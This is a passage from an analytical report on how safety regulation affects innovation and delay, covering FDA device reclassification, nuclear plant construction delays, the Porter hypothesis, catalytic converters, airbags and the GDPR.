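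The timing of the increases helps distinguish delayed products from ones that would not otherwise have existed. Submissions jumped as soon as the lighter rules took effect. Nobody can develop a device that quickly, so companies must already have developed some of these products, and they may have been selling some of them in Europe. Patents rose gradually over the following years, which suggests the change also led to new research. Firms with the least experience of the FDA increased their submissions by about 850 percent, compared with about 50 percent for the most experienced, so the old requirements had probably held back newcomers most.

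Rogers found no consistent, statistically significant change in deaths and serious injuries after devices moved from Class III to Class II. This is only mildly reassuring, because his preferred estimate showed a rise in hospitalisations big enough to matter, and with just 12 device types he could easily have missed a real increase in harm.

More surprisingly, when devices moved from Class II to Class I, hospitalisations fell by 61 to 71 percent compared with what Rogers would have expected without the change. He thinks this is because FDA clearance had given manufacturers some protection against lawsuits, and losing it made them more careful. Two findings support this explanation. The improvement was greater among large companies, which have more to lose in court, and there was no improvement after a 2015 change to devices whose makers had no such protection. Total injuries could also fall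 if doctors used a device less, but the pattern was similar for the 15 device types where he could adjust for use.

Medical procedures that used the Class I devices also became an estimated 32 percent cheaper. He used a language model to match devices to procedures, and the estimated price fall was less than half as large when he used matches made by human experts.

The moves to Class II show the combined effect of lighter requirements, including less clinical evidence, lower costs and usually a shorter review. Rogers can't say how much each contributed. The moves to Class I also changed who could sue, so they don't show what would happen if a government abolished approval but left liability law unchanged.

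The FDA chose these devices because it thought they needed less control, so their results are a poor guide to what would happen with a new heart valve. Rogers found that older types of device did better after reclassification. He estimates that moving a type from Class III to Class II increases the share of serious injuries only if the type is less than about 30 years old. More than 80 percent of current Class III types are older than that. The 30-year figure comes from fitting a line to a small number of devices, so it is a reason for the FDA to re-examine old devices but not a safe rule for when to relax controls.

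### How much would a faster approval be worth?

In 2026 Tomas Philipson, one of the economists who had studied user fees, published a much larger estimate of the cost of delay in a study for Unleash Prosperity, a free-market group. He wrote in *The FDA's New Leaders Can Unleash Innovation* (2026) that cutting a year off the FDA's "decade-long approval process" would be worth about $10 trillion, and cutting one to six years between $10 trillion and $49 trillion. The Daily Signal's *The Trump Administration's Best Healthcare Idea Isn't the One Getting Attention* (2026) gives the study's range as $4 trillion to $61 trillion. The $61 trillion figure also appears in FEE's *The Hidden Impact of Government Delays* (2026), an opinion piece that opens with the dispute over regulating AI.

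Most of this total is Philipson's estimate of how much patients value medical products beyond what they pay for them, not money that anyone would receive. In his example, someone who would pay $100 to be able to brush their teeth for a year, but pays $5 for the toothbrush, gains about 20 times the price. For medical products, he puts the multiple at around 15. The total is very sensitive to this multiple, because halving it would halve the estimated gain to patients.

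The year that Philipson wants to save would mostly have to come from trials. If the FDA meets its ten-month target, an instant decision would save less than a year, and could not save six. Philipson agrees that the agency's review time isn't the main problem. He told Fox Business, in *The overlooked reason why new drugs take so long*, that a drug takes about a decade to get through the FDA, and in his report he blames tests of effectiveness more than tests of safety.

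This makes the estimate much less useful for judging the FDA than it first appears. Patients would gain from getting the same drugs a year earlier, but shorter effectiveness trials will identify fewer of the drugs that don't work. The stent research found that patients benefited from longer trials than Europe required, even after allowing for the wait. Recruiting patients faster is a better way to save a year than recruiting fewer of them.

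Some of Philipson's proposals could save time without losing evidence. Unleash Prosperity's *Trump Can Win the Race To Cure Deadly Diseases* quotes his plan for six reforms modelled on Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to develop Covid-19 vaccines quickly. In the first, the FDA would give companies better guidance on individual diseases. Something similar seems to have shortened approvals in Stern's study of devices.

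Delay can be expensive even when an agency is hurrying. Mulligan estimated that a half-year delay in approving the vaccines cost the United States about a trillion dollars, according to a summary by the Becker Friedman Institute at the University of Chicago. That is an extreme case, since the whole country was waiting for the same product and people were dying of the disease in the meantime. A six-month delay would matter far less for a new drug that works about as well as the ones already on sale.

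## How much of the delay in building nuclear plants came from safety rules?

Nuclear power is probably the most popular example of a technology that safety rules held back. In the late 1960s an American electricity company could plan, license and build a reactor in six or seven years. A decade later it needed ten or eleven, according to *Delays in Nuclear Reactor Licensing and Construction* (Ehrlich, 1979), a study for the Congressional Budget Office. Safety rules multiplied over the same period, and many people blamed them. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, put the total at 12 to 15 years and claimed that the regulatory process took up the "overwhelming majority" of it (*Nuclear Siting and Licensing Act (H.R. 11704 -S.2775)*). GAO's *The Department of Energy's Nuclear Powerplant Siting and Licensing Bill* (1978) gives 10 to 12 years, with four for licensing and more than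 six for construction.

GAO's split doesn't mean regulators were blameless, because rules kept changing during construction. A drug company submits a finished product to the FDA, whereas a reactor's owner could get permission to build, borrow the money and start pouring concrete, then learn that the requirements had changed.

### Late before Three Mile Island, and later after it

The Energy Information Administration's *An Analysis of Nuclear Power Plant Construction Costs* (1986) compares what American plant owners expected when construction began with what happened. Its costs are "overnight" costs in 1982 dollars, which include land, labour, materials and equipment but leave out interest, as if each plant had been built in one night.

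| Construction began | Expected time | Actual time | Expected cost per kilowatt | Actual cost per kilowatt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1966–67 | 52 months | 91 months | $298 | $623 |
| 1968–69 | 55 months | 107 months | $361 | $1,062 |
| 1970–71 | 59 months | 132 months | $404 | $1,407 |
| 1972–73 | 65 months | 131 months | $594 | $1,891 |
| 1974–75 | 68 months | 132 months | $615 | $2,346 |
| 1976–77 | 74 months | 112 months | $794 | $2,132 |

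Part of the improvement in the last row comes from which plants the agency counted. It included only those due to open by the end of 1986, so a reactor begun in 1977 could appear only if it was expected to take less than ten years.

The reactors begun in 1966 and 1967 were ready by about 1975 on average, more than three years late and four years before the accident at Three Mile Island. Some of the early problems had little to do with safety. *Cost Escalation in Nuclear Power*, a report from the California Institute of Technology, links cost increases before 1970 to bottlenecks among builders and suppliers.

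Then the rules began to change quickly. In the Calvert Cliffs case of 1971, a court told the Atomic Energy Commission, which then licensed reactors, to weigh environmental effects more carefully under NEPA, and applications piled up. *Reasons for Delay in Powerplant Licensing and Construction* (Messing, 1978) reports that the time between a company's environmental report and the final impact statement averaged almost 23 months in 1970 and 1971. By 1973 the average was down to ten months, so the backlog was temporary. Regulators also wrote increasingly specific standards during the 1970s for placing concrete and testing steel reinforcement, as *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) describes.

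In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had taken over licensing, demanded more documentation of safe building practices and, in the same period, began stationing its own inspectors on construction sites. According to the Breakthrough Institute's *Nuclear Costs Reconsidered*, about a third of the American fleet was under construction when the accident happened, and those plants' delays and costs rose steeply.

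### How a new requirement delays a half-built reactor

Suppose a company has spent $2 billion on a reactor when the regulator decides that the cables for two backup safety systems must run through separate fireproof channels. Engineers take four months to redraw the plans. Workers then spend six months ripping out and replacing finished cabling, while other crews wait because they can't close the walls. If nothing else delays the plant, it opens ten months late. At 10 percent interest, the delay costs the company about $167 million on the $2 billion already spent, on top of the new cables and the idle crews' wages.

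If the company had known about the rule at the start, the engineers would have drawn separate channels. The plant would have cost a little more and might not have opened any later.

These delays can cause further delays. The Energy Information Administration points out that a longer project gives the regulator more time to change another rule before the plant is finished. The company may have to lay off workers during a pause and hire replacements afterwards, and morale falls on sites where the completion date keeps being pushed back.

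Eash-Gates and colleagues note that interest made up about 65 percent of the total cost of plants begun in the mid-1970s, up from 35 percent for plants begun a decade earlier. Yet the Energy Information Administration attributes only a quarter of the rise in real costs to financing and other effects of time, and three quarters to the larger quantities of labour, materials and equipment used in each plant. The estimates differ mainly because the agency removed inflation, which was so high that real interest rates were negative in five of the years between 1971 and 1981.

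Both regulators and plant owners ordered changes. A 1977 GAO report that Messing quotes found that owners often altered a design during construction to make the plant cheaper or easier to run.

### Whom the builders blamed

Messing, who worked for an environmental advocacy group, counted the reasons that electricity companies gave a federal agency for opening large coal and nuclear plants late between 1967 and 1976. The companies named supplier problems 154 times, labour problems 142 times and regulatory problems 51 times. Regulatory problems made up about 12 percent of all the reasons they gave.

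Figures for 1973, which cover only nuclear plants, measure how long delays lasted rather than how often each reason was given. The companies attributed 84 of the 261 plant-months lost to poor labour productivity, 68 to late equipment and 23, or about 9 percent, to regulatory changes. The regulatory share is surprisingly low, since an electricity company would presumably rather blame the government than its own management. But a crew that installs the same pipes twice because of a new rule will also look unproductive, so some regulatory delay may have been counted as poor labour productivity. The figures also leave out reactors that were still unfinished, where changing rules may have caused more delay.

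Ehrlich measured delay as the gap between target and actual dates. He used one sample of reactors that had received construction permits between July 1975 and the end of 1977, and another of reactors still under construction. He concluded that about two thirds of the delay had causes that no reform of the regulatory process would affect. The longest delays, more than a year on average, came when demand for electricity fell short of forecasts or the company had trouble raising money. Safety and environmental questions during licensing typically added about six months, though this ranged from nothing to two years. Public participation added about another six months.

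Congress could hope to remove the remaining third of the delay, or 12 to 18 months per reactor. This differs from attributable delay because a target date already includes the time the company expects to spend on regulation, so the full effect of having the rules could be larger.

Researchers disagreed most about the public's role. Messing found that legal challenges and public participation caused delays too rarely to matter statistically. Cohen (1979), in *Essays on the Economics of Licensing Nuclear Power Plants*, studied plants licensed between 1967 and 1978 and found that public participation had a major effect on licensing and costs. She traced this effect to the regulators' inability to resolve certain issues. The findings may differ because many of the plants in Messing's data probably got their permits before opponents were well organised.

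Charles Komanoff, an energy consultant, compared nuclear plants with coal plants. Builders of both paid the same rising wages, so a gap in costs should reflect something specific to nuclear power. Komanoff wrote in Multinational Monitor (1986) that his study, finished in 1981, was one of three independent studies of completed plants that found nuclear costs rising faster than coal costs. Another, by a team from Harvard and MIT, found nuclear costs rising two to three times as fast between the late 1960s and the mid-1970s. Coal plants are an imperfect control because they faced new rules too, and NRRI (1980), a study of construction overruns, notes that their costs also rose.

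Regulation is only one of the things specific to nuclear power. The plants were getting larger and more complicated, and many of their owners had never built one. Komanoff (1985) criticised industry and government forecasters for confusing expectation with fact. They made forecasts by adding up the parts of a planned plant, which was a poor guide for an immature technology with changing rules and often mediocre managers.

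The Energy Information Administration built on Komanoff's methods and tried to separate regulation from management, but couldn't. No good measure of the amount of regulation existed, and every substitute rose steadily with time, as did the industry's experience. One of its results does show that management mattered a great deal. Electricity companies that managed construction themselves built reactors for about 35 percent less than those that hired an outside contractor to do it, although they all answered to the same regulator. (Companies confident enough to manage their own construction may have been better at it from the start.)

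### The cost of a containment building

The most detailed cost breakdown comes from Eash-Gates and colleagues at MIT. They first looked at a standard Westinghouse reactor between 1976 and 1987, when its basic design stayed the same but its cost rose rapidly. Indirect costs, such as engineering, supervision and temporary buildings on site, made up 72 percent of the increase.

The Institute for Progress takes the 72 percent as a sign that growing regulation forced builders to hire more engineers and managers. A government cost database last updated in 1988 gives this view some support. It lists as causes the spread of safety rules and standards, constant design changes in response to them, managers preoccupied with inspections, and low morale resulting from all of these. But it includes no figures for how much each one cost.

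Eash-Gates and colleagues modelled what drove up the cost of the containment building, the airtight steel and concrete structure that keeps radioactive material in during an accident. Its direct cost per unit of the plant's capacity more than doubled between 1976 and 2017. They attribute about 30 percent of the increase to safety staff and inspections interfering with the work, another 30 percent to research and development (mostly design changes), and the remaining 40 percent or so to a decline in how well the work was done.

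The 30 percent for safety leaves out some effects of regulation and includes a change that regulation doesn't fully explain. The researchers counted the quality programmes that builders set up to satisfy the NRC partly as research and development, and they put falling morale under declining performance even though changing rules may have caused some of it. The biggest single contribution after 1987 came from a steel shell five times as thick as before. Westinghouse needed the extra thickness for a new cooling system that relies on natural air flow, but it wanted a plant that was simpler and easier to build as well as safer, so safety rules don't fully explain the extra steel.

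The building also accounted for only 3 to 4 percent of a plant's cost before 1987, and the study measures cost rather than construction time. It therefore doesn't support the claim that safety rules caused 30 percent of the delay.

Its figures on labour bear more directly on delay. Between 1976 and 1987, the amount of steel that workers installed per hour fell by 40 percent and the amount of concrete by half, while productivity in American construction as a whole fell by only about 14 percent. The steepest drop at nuclear sites came between 1979 and 1980, just after Three Mile Island, which is hard to explain without the regulator's response. But a survey at six plants found that workers got nothing done for 75 percent of their scheduled hours, and more than a quarter of this lost time was due to missing materials and tools, which is mostly a failure of management.

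| Study | What it measured | Linked to regulation | Linked to other causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messing | Months lost at nuclear plants in 1973 | 9% from regulatory changes | 32% from low productivity, 26% from late equipment |
| Ehrlich | Missed target dates in the 1970s | About a third, which reform could address | About two thirds, mainly demand and finance |
| Energy Information Administration | Cost and building time of plants begun in 1966–77 | Not separable from management | Not separable from regulation |
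| Eash-Gates and colleagues | Direct cost of the containment building, 1976–2017 | About 30% from safety interference | About 30% from research and design, 40% from declining performance |

### France, South Korea and the United States

Reactor costs have risen much more in some countries than in others, which suggests that safety improvements do not inevitably make reactors slower and more expensive to build. In *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors*, Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus (2016) collected overnight costs for 349 reactors in seven countries, 58 percent of all reactors built. Costs rose rapidly in the United States but much less in many other countries, and in some periods and places they fell. They concluded that nuclear technology has "no inherent cost escalation trend".

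South Korea is the usual example of falling costs. Sources differ on France. The Breakthrough Institute's *Not Dead Yet* lists it among countries with fairly stable costs, while *Breakthrough’s Nuclear Cost Paper Most Downloaded of the Year at Energy Policy* (2016), a notice about the same research in Michele Kearney's Nuclear Wire, groups it with the United States, where costs rose. Both descriptions could be fair if French costs rose slowly. Lovering and Nordhaus worked at the institute, which favours nuclear power.

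Koomey, Hultman and Grubler, who had published some of the earlier, gloomier studies, objected in *A reply to “Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors”* (2016) that overnight costs leave out interest and that the new paper ignored known problems with the French data. In the abstract, they also called its data on early experimental and demonstration reactors misleading. The objection about interest matters most for a study of delay, because two identical plants built with the same labour and materials have the same overnight cost even if work on one stops for five years partway through.

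Eash-Gates and colleagues warn that independently verified reactor costs from China, Japan and South Korea are mostly missing, so building times are a better comparison. These also favour East Asia, as the same researchers report that the three countries have built reactors faster than the global median since 1990.

France and South Korea ran large nuclear programmes under serious safety regulation without the delays seen in the United States. This doesn't prove that American rules caused the difference, because France and South Korea also built more copies of the same design, often with the same companies, and had government support. In France, costs fell when one firm built several plants of the same model. Flamanville 3, a more recent French reactor of a newer design, has run late and over budget, so a country's regulatory system doesn't by itself guarantee quick construction.

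Eash-Gates and colleagues examined the four standard reactor designs built most often in the United States and found that all four became more expensive to build as the industry built more of them. For three of the four, the first plant was the cheapest. One reason may be that the rest of the plant differed from site to site even when the reactor design was the same. American builders may have lost much of the advantage of a standard design because both owners and regulators changed it.

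### Vogtle and the British taskforce

The expansion of the Vogtle plant in Georgia was one of only two American nuclear projects to start construction since the 1990s. By 2020 the expected cost of its two reactors had risen from $14 billion to $25 billion, and the second reactor didn't enter service until 2024. The owners of the other project, VC Summer in South Carolina, abandoned it in 2017 after spending $9 billion.

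Both projects used large prefabricated steel modules to save time on site, but workers still placed concrete eight to thirteen times more slowly than industry guidelines assumed, and steel three to four times more slowly. Eash-Gates and colleagues suggest that gaps in skills and extra quality checks on the modules may explain this. The checks stem partly from regulation, but a long break in building reactors would have left few experienced workers under any rules.

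Britain has had a similar break, with no new reactor completed since 1995. *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (Fingleton, 2025) calls Britain the most expensive place in the world to build nuclear projects. John Fingleton, an economist and former competition regulator, led the government taskforce that wrote the review. The taskforce blamed overlapping regulators, overcautious decisions and laws that put process before results, as well as indecisive ministers and an industry with little financial reason to control costs.

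The taskforce mainly complains that regulation is too strict, not that rules change during construction. British law requires operators to reduce a risk unless the cost of doing so is "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit. The taskforce found that operators and regulators often went much further than the law required. Operators rarely objected because they feared that doing so would cause delays or damage their reputation. One operator said it had rejected a faster method of modular manufacturing partly because it thought the regulator would dislike it, but the regulator said nobody had asked about the method.

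Stories like this make the diagnosis believable, but they don't show how much of the delay came from safety rules. Fingleton didn't cite the consultation responses behind his case studies, partly so that people could speak openly, so outsiders can't easily check the case studies. He recommended that a single commission make the final decision on major nuclear questions and that the government set a national standard for how much risk is tolerable. The UK government accepted all 47 recommendations in principle. It is putting one lead regulator in charge of each project immediately and expects to finish the reforms by the end of 2027, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *UK overhauls nuclear regulation*.

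The American regulator, the NRC, has traditionally written detailed rules, but for advanced reactors it is shifting towards setting goals and letting companies decide how to meet them, as Fingleton notes. Britain already regulates mainly this way. Setting goals gives the designer of an unusual reactor more freedom, but it also gives officials more room for judgment. A company that can't tell in advance what will satisfy the regulator may still have to redesign the plant halfway through.

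### Strict rules or changing ones?

The American figures allow a rough test. The Energy Information Administration used the date construction began as a stand-in for the rules in force then. After allowing for other factors, it found that building time rose by about 3 percent with each later starting year for reactors begun before 1972. At that rate, a building time of 91 months would grow to about 102 months over four years. The reactors begun in 1970 and 1971 took 132 months. Most of the increase must therefore have come from causes other than stricter rules at the start of construction, such as larger plants, bad management or requirements added later.

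The effect on cost was larger. Each later starting year was associated with about 9 percent higher overnight cost, enough to double the cost in eight years. Starting year is a crude measure of how strict the rules were, because it also reflects the industry's growing experience, which should have made building faster and cheaper and so may hide part of the rules' effect. Still, this suggests that strict rules mainly made American reactors more expensive, while rule changes during construction caused more of the regulatory delay. The collapse in productivity after Three Mile Island, at plants whose design was supposed to be settled, is consistent with this. However, nobody has separated the effect of changing rules from that of poor management, and by Ehrlich's figures, weak demand and shortages of money delayed reactors more than either strict rules or changing rules did.

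One way to reduce these delays is to set the requirements before construction begins and not change them afterward. Ehrlich estimated that standard designs could take 12 to 18 months off the safety review, but only if the government stopped ordering changes to existing reactors. He warned that this meant treating the technology as mature and its risks as acceptable. His study came out in March 1979, the month of the meltdown at Three Mile Island. About 90 American reactors were under construction at the time, and a promise not to change their requirements would have made it harder to correct any weaknesses they shared with the Three Mile Island reactor.

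## Do safety rules reduce innovation or redirect it?

A safety rule can change what engineers try to invent as well as when their products come out. Suppose a new law requires cleaner exhaust, and a carmaker moves 20 of its 100 engineers onto the problem without changing its research spending. The company will probably invent more ways to clean exhaust and fewer other things. Someone who counts exhaust patents will conclude that the law promoted innovation, while someone who counts new engines may conclude the opposite.

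### The Porter hypothesis

In 1995 Michael Porter and Claas van der Linde argued that well-designed environmental rules can prompt innovation that offsets some or all of the cost of complying, a claim now known as the Porter hypothesis. It contradicts the usual assumption that firms already do whatever is profitable, so a new constraint can only cost them money. Lee, Veloso and Hounshell (2007) summarise the reasoning in *Linking Induced Technological Change, Competitiveness and Environmental Regulation*. Firms waste resources without noticing, and can find that waste when a rule makes them re-examine how they work. If other countries later adopt similar rules, the firms that had to comply early will also have a head start.

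Researchers distinguish three versions of the hypothesis:

- **Weak:** environmental rules lead firms to innovate, whether or not the innovation pays for itself.
- **Narrow:** flexible rules, which set a target and let firms choose how to meet it, give firms more reason to innovate.
- **Strong:** the benefits of the innovation exceed the cost of complying.

The weak version is easy to satisfy, since a firm that has to cut its pollution will often need to invent a way to do it. Only the strong version would show that a rule cost industry nothing overall, and it does seem to hold sometimes. When the United States banned ozone-destroying CFC gases from aerosol cans, companies developed new propellants and pump sprays that were cheaper than what they replaced, according to Lee, Hounshell and Veloso (2007), in *Innovation and Technology Policy*. But this is one of the most cited successes, so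 it is a poor guide to what usually happens.

Critics replied that complying costs far more than firms can recover through innovation. Supporters could point to research showing that environmental rules did not seem to harm the competitiveness of American manufacturers. But Palmer, Oates and Portney (1995) argued that this was because compliance was a small part of manufacturers' total costs and other major countries had rules that were not very different.

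Later research has not settled the argument. Lee and colleagues count the results of Jaffe and Palmer (1997), among others, as some support for Porter. Other researchers have adopted Jaffe and Palmer's wording of the narrow version. In *Regulation and Innovation*, Abdul-Rahman and Nafizah report that a 2013 review by Ambec and colleagues found mixed evidence. The government agency Innovate UK commissioned their review, which Britain's Innovation and Research Caucus published in November 2025.

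Their review covers studies of several industries. The results for environmental rules in manufacturing include these:

| Where and when | What happened under stricter environmental rules |
|---|---|
| European countries, 1997–2009 | Firms patented more, but productivity did not change |
| United Kingdom, 2000–2006 | Firms had less reason to invest in innovation unrelated to the environment |
| China, 2002–2009 | Firms produced more patents on pollution control |
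| China, 2000–2014 | Firms introduced more new technology, but became less competitive as exporters |
| United States, 1983–1992 | More monitoring and enforcement gave firms no additional reason to innovate |

This evidence supports the weak version fairly well. The European result fits the weak version but not the strong one, although productivity gains might take longer to appear. The British result is evidence of redirection, because firms that invested more in cleaner processes had less reason to invest in other things.

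Abdul-Rahman and Nafizah conclude that environmental and safety rules generally stimulate new technology in manufacturing. Their tables mostly list the direction of each effect but not its size, so one large loss could outweigh several small gains. They also note that most research covers environmental rules in manufacturing and drug rules in pharmaceuticals, and that little covers emerging sectors.

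The evidence on safety rules in manufacturing is much thinner. One South Korean study found that companies with a favourable view of safety rules were more innovative than others, but this may be because innovative companies find the rules easier to comply with. Abdul-Rahman and Nafizah also credit American workplace safety standards with driving the development of robots for hazardous jobs and virtual-reality training. But companies had other reasons to want robots, and the review doesn't compare what companies did with what they would have done without the standards.

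Rules can also move innovation from one firm to another. A study of drug companies in the United States and Britain between 1960 and 1980 found that regulation made research less productive at smaller firms, while larger firms benefited from less competition. An industry total could fail to show this shift at all, but the shift would still matter if the small firms had been working on the more unusual drugs.

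### The catalytic converter

The American car industry is the best-known test of whether a government can make companies invent something. *Experiments in technology forcing* (Gerard and Lave, 2007) defines technology forcing as setting a standard that no existing technology can meet. Congress did this with the Clean Air Act amendments of 1970, which required new cars to emit 90 percent less carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons (mostly unburnt fuel) by 1975, and 90 percent less nitrogen oxides by 1976.

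There was good reason to think carmakers wouldn't do this unprompted. According to Johnson's *Regulating and Re-regulating the Automobile*, Phil Myers, the president of the Society for Automotive Engineers, wrote in 1970 that individual buyers would not choose to pay more for a cleaner car. The buyer pays for the equipment, but most of the benefit goes to other people who breathe the air. Lee Iacocca, then a senior executive at Ford, warned that the law could do "irreparable damage to the American economy".

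In spring 1972 Volvo, Chrysler, Ford, General Motors and International Harvester asked for the limits to be suspended. The EPA, the new federal environmental agency, held three weeks of hearings and refused all five on 12 May. A company had to show, among other things, that effective technology wasn't available, according to the D.C. Circuit's opinion in *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus* (1973). After the dispute reached that court, the agency's head, William Ruckelshaus, gave the industry one more year but set tough interim limits. Time reported that he had outraged both sides about equally. Congress postponed the full limits again in 1977.

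| Pollutant | Original deadline for a 90% cut | Later deadline | Change to the final limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrocarbons | 1975 | 1980 | None (0.41 grams per mile) |
| Carbon monoxide | 1975 | 1981 | None (3.4 grams per mile) |
| Nitrogen oxides | 1976 | 1981 | Loosened from 0.4 to 1.0 grams per mile |

The emission limits were delayed longer than the technology for meeting them. A catalytic converter is a chamber in the exhaust system with a coating that speeds up the reactions that break down pollutants. Manufacturers introduced converters for hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide in 1975, the year of the original deadline, and converters that also treated nitrogen oxides in 1981, according to the National Academies' *State and Federal Standards for Mobile-Source Emissions* (2006). The interim limits were evidently strict enough to bring the first converters into use, even though cars didn't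 yet have to achieve the full 90 percent cut.

The carmakers were therefore wrong about the economy but had a point about the timetable. They were also right that cutting emissions would be expensive. The EPA later estimated that a 90 percent reduction added about $746 to the cost of a car.

Lee and colleagues used patents to test whether the law had caused the inventions. They collected 2,098 American emission-control patents that companies applied for between 1970 and 1998. Applications rose sharply in the early 1970s, fell from the middle of the decade, stayed below 50 a year until the late 1980s and then rose again. Congress set tougher limits in 1970 and 1990, and added none in between. The pattern held after the researchers accounted for the total number of car patents, and it appeared among both carmakers and their suppliers.

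The timing is good evidence for the weak version of the Porter hypothesis. Patenting fell in the years when Congress was postponing the limits, which suggests that companies were responding to pressure from the limits and not just to a general interest in cleaner cars. But patenting may have fallen partly because engineers had less left to invent once they had a workable converter. Lee and colleagues think companies may have developed the more advanced converter by the mid-1970s but doubted they could perfect it in time.

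The evidence is weaker for the strong version of Porter's claim, that regulation can make firms more competitive. Lee and colleagues found that American firms increased their patenting in the early 1970s, even after accounting for what foreign firms were doing, and they take this as partial support for the claim. The effect disappeared in the 1990s. A lead in patents also doesn't repay the cost of the equipment, and Lee and colleagues say they don't know whether the extra work displaced other research.

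In 1974 a study by Columbia, Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology recommended delaying the final limits, according to the Congressional Record, on the grounds that carmakers would otherwise commit themselves to the converter and have no resources left to develop different kinds of engine. The law allowed any technology, and Honda and Chrysler introduced new engine designs in 1975 as another way to meet the interim limits. The later limit on nitrogen oxides left manufacturers much less choice. In this case a flexible rule with a very demanding target may have narrowed the range of inventions almost as much as an order to fit converters would have.

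A Department of Transportation report on the more advanced converter lists tightening limits as one of several forces behind it, along with cheaper mass-produced parts and some carmakers' wish to defend their share of the American market. Some later innovation also had benefits beyond cleaner air. The Air & Waste Management Association (2009) quotes a member of General Motors' Camaro design team who in 1995 credited federal limits for improvements that increased power and fuel economy as well as reducing pollution.

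### The airbag

The government tried technology forcing on car safety in the same year, with the same manufacturers, and it went much worse. In 1970 the federal road safety agency, now called the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, required cars to protect occupants automatically in a 30-mile-an-hour frontal crash. Only 25 to 30 percent of motorists wore seat belts at the time. Officials expected manufacturers to use airbags, in the front seats by July 1973 and in every seat a year later.

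Lee and colleagues report that General Motors then tested airbags in 1,000 Chevrolets, ordered 100,000 sensor systems and offered airbags as an option on some of its 1974 cars. It sold about 10,000 cars with airbags in three years. Meanwhile, the agency had accepted an alternative, a device that stopped the car from starting until the occupants buckled up. Drivers hated it, and General Motors gave up on airbags and joined the rest of the industry in opposing the rule. Airbags came back in 1988, about 15 years after their introduction, when Chrysler made them standard in all its American cars.

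This time the rule came late, and so did a safety technology that at least one company already knew how to build. Mashaw and Harfst say in *From Command and Control to Collaboration and Deference* that deferring to the industry's timetable in this way may well have led to more deaths.

Economists David Gerard and Lester Lave argue that the outcomes differed because the agencies enforced the rules differently. The safety agency could postpone its own deadlines, while the EPA needed an Act of Congress, so manufacturers had more to gain from fighting the safety agency. This explanation is slightly too simple, because Ruckelshaus granted the first extra year himself, although the postponements to 1980 and 1981 did come from Congress. *Implementing technology-forcing policies* (Gerard and Lave, 2005) examines the emission limits separately, and the National Academies cite it on what makes such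 policies work.

Lee and colleagues object that this explanation assumes the two technologies were equally ready. Manufacturers had introduced both by 1975, but having a system in a few cars doesn't show that it is ready for all of them. People disputed, for instance, whether early airbags were safe for occupants sitting out of position. The difference in enforcement probably mattered, but we can't tell from the history how long a well-enforced airbag rule would have taken.

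It is also unclear what brought airbags back. John Graham, who wrote a history of the dispute, thought the main reason was that buyers had become willing to pay for safety. Lee and colleagues found that airbag patents increased with the cost of complying with safety rules, while seat belt patents didn't, and concluded that regulation mattered too. This is plausible because the government had reinstated the requirement in 1984, four years before Chrysler acted. The two causes may well have worked together. *The Ability of Automakers to Introduce a Costly, Regulated New Technology*, a case study, found that growing demand for safety and the manufacturers' own strategies largely offset the potential cost of the airbag rules.

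The agency has since become much more cautious. According to Mashaw and Harfst, it lost important court cases over its early rules and by the mid-1980s was mostly recalling defective cars. When it returned to writing rules around 2000, it largely required equipment that manufacturers were already installing or planning to install in many, sometimes nearly all, of their cars. Most of that equipment might have become almost universal without the rules.

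Rules of this kind rarely delay a new car, give manufacturers little reason to sue, and do little to prompt invention. A researcher who studied only these rules would conclude that safety regulation barely harms innovation, but would reach the same conclusion by studying rules that had no effect. The 1970 emission limits were a more useful test because companies couldn't meet them without changing what they did.

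### French factories and European apps

People arguing about technology regulation often cite two studies that find losses, but neither study examines a safety rule like those for cars or medicines.

Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen (2023) studied French companies around a size threshold above which additional labour rules apply. A firm just below the threshold has a reason to stay small, and therefore less reason to invent something that would make it grow. Abdul-Rahman and Nafizah report that the rules reduced incremental innovation, meaning small improvements, as measured by how often later patents cited the inventions and how new the wording of the inventions' own patents was.

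The study design is attractive because it compares firms that are similar apart from their distance from the threshold. The result is only weak evidence on whether crash tests or emission limits reduce innovation, since labour rules don't require a better product and give engineers nothing new to invent. It is more relevant to how governments design safety rules. A law that applies only to firms above a certain size spares small companies the cost, but it also gives a growing company a reason to stay just below that size. The strength of that incentive depends on how much the extra rules cost compared with the gain from growing, so the French estimate can't simply be applied to other laws.

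Janssen and colleagues (2022) also found losses among mobile apps after the European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, took effect in 2018. The GDPR governs how companies collect and use personal data. It doesn't require an app to get approval before release, so any effect on launches must come from costs, fear of penalties or the loss of a business model.

The GDPR is closer to safety regulation than French labour law is, because it limits what a product may do in order to protect its users. But as with the medicines that never appeared after 1962, a count of missing apps doesn't show how much the public lost. Some might have been useful, while others might have made money by collecting data their users wanted to keep private.

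Other research suggests that the GDPR hurt some firms financially and redirected some innovation. Vinals Musquera and Babwah Brennen describe findings that the law reduced revenue and venture funding, and that some firms moved from radically new products to incremental ones. One study of 61 countries found that firms heavily exposed to European markets lost an average of 8 percent of their profits and 2 percent of their sales. Small technology firms lost more, while big providers of IT services showed no significant decline. The law also increased demand for technology that protects privacy, so some innovation shifted toward it.

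The French rules seem to have discouraged small improvements, whereas the GDPR pushed some firms towards them. Under the French rules, only a major invention may justify growing past a size threshold. The GDPR may have had the opposite effect because a company can more easily judge whether a small change to an existing product is legal than whether an entirely new product is. If so, there is no general answer to whether regulation favours major inventions or small improvements.

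### Is uncertainty worse than strictness?

People on both sides of the argument about regulation tend to accept that unclear rules do more harm than strict ones. Vinals Musquera and Babwah Brennen make this case, arguing that the evidence on regulation as a whole is mixed but that regulatory uncertainty consistently discourages investment and innovation.

The reasoning is simplest for an investment that a company can't undo. Suppose a company could spend $100 million on a factory for a new product, and the government will decide in a year how strictly to regulate it. With mild rules the factory would be worth $160 million, and with strict rules $60 million. The company thinks both are equally likely.

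If the company builds the factory now, it gains $10 million on average. If it waits, it will build only if the rules are mild, which gives it $60 million half of the time, or $30 million on average. So it should wait unless the lost year would cost it more than $20 million, perhaps because a rival would build first. If it could resell the factory for what it paid, it would have no reason to wait.

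| What the company expects | Value of the factory | Best decision |
|---|---|---|
| Mild rules, for certain | $160 million | Build now |
| Rules halfway between, for certain | $110 million | Build now |
| Strict rules, for certain | $60 million | Never build |
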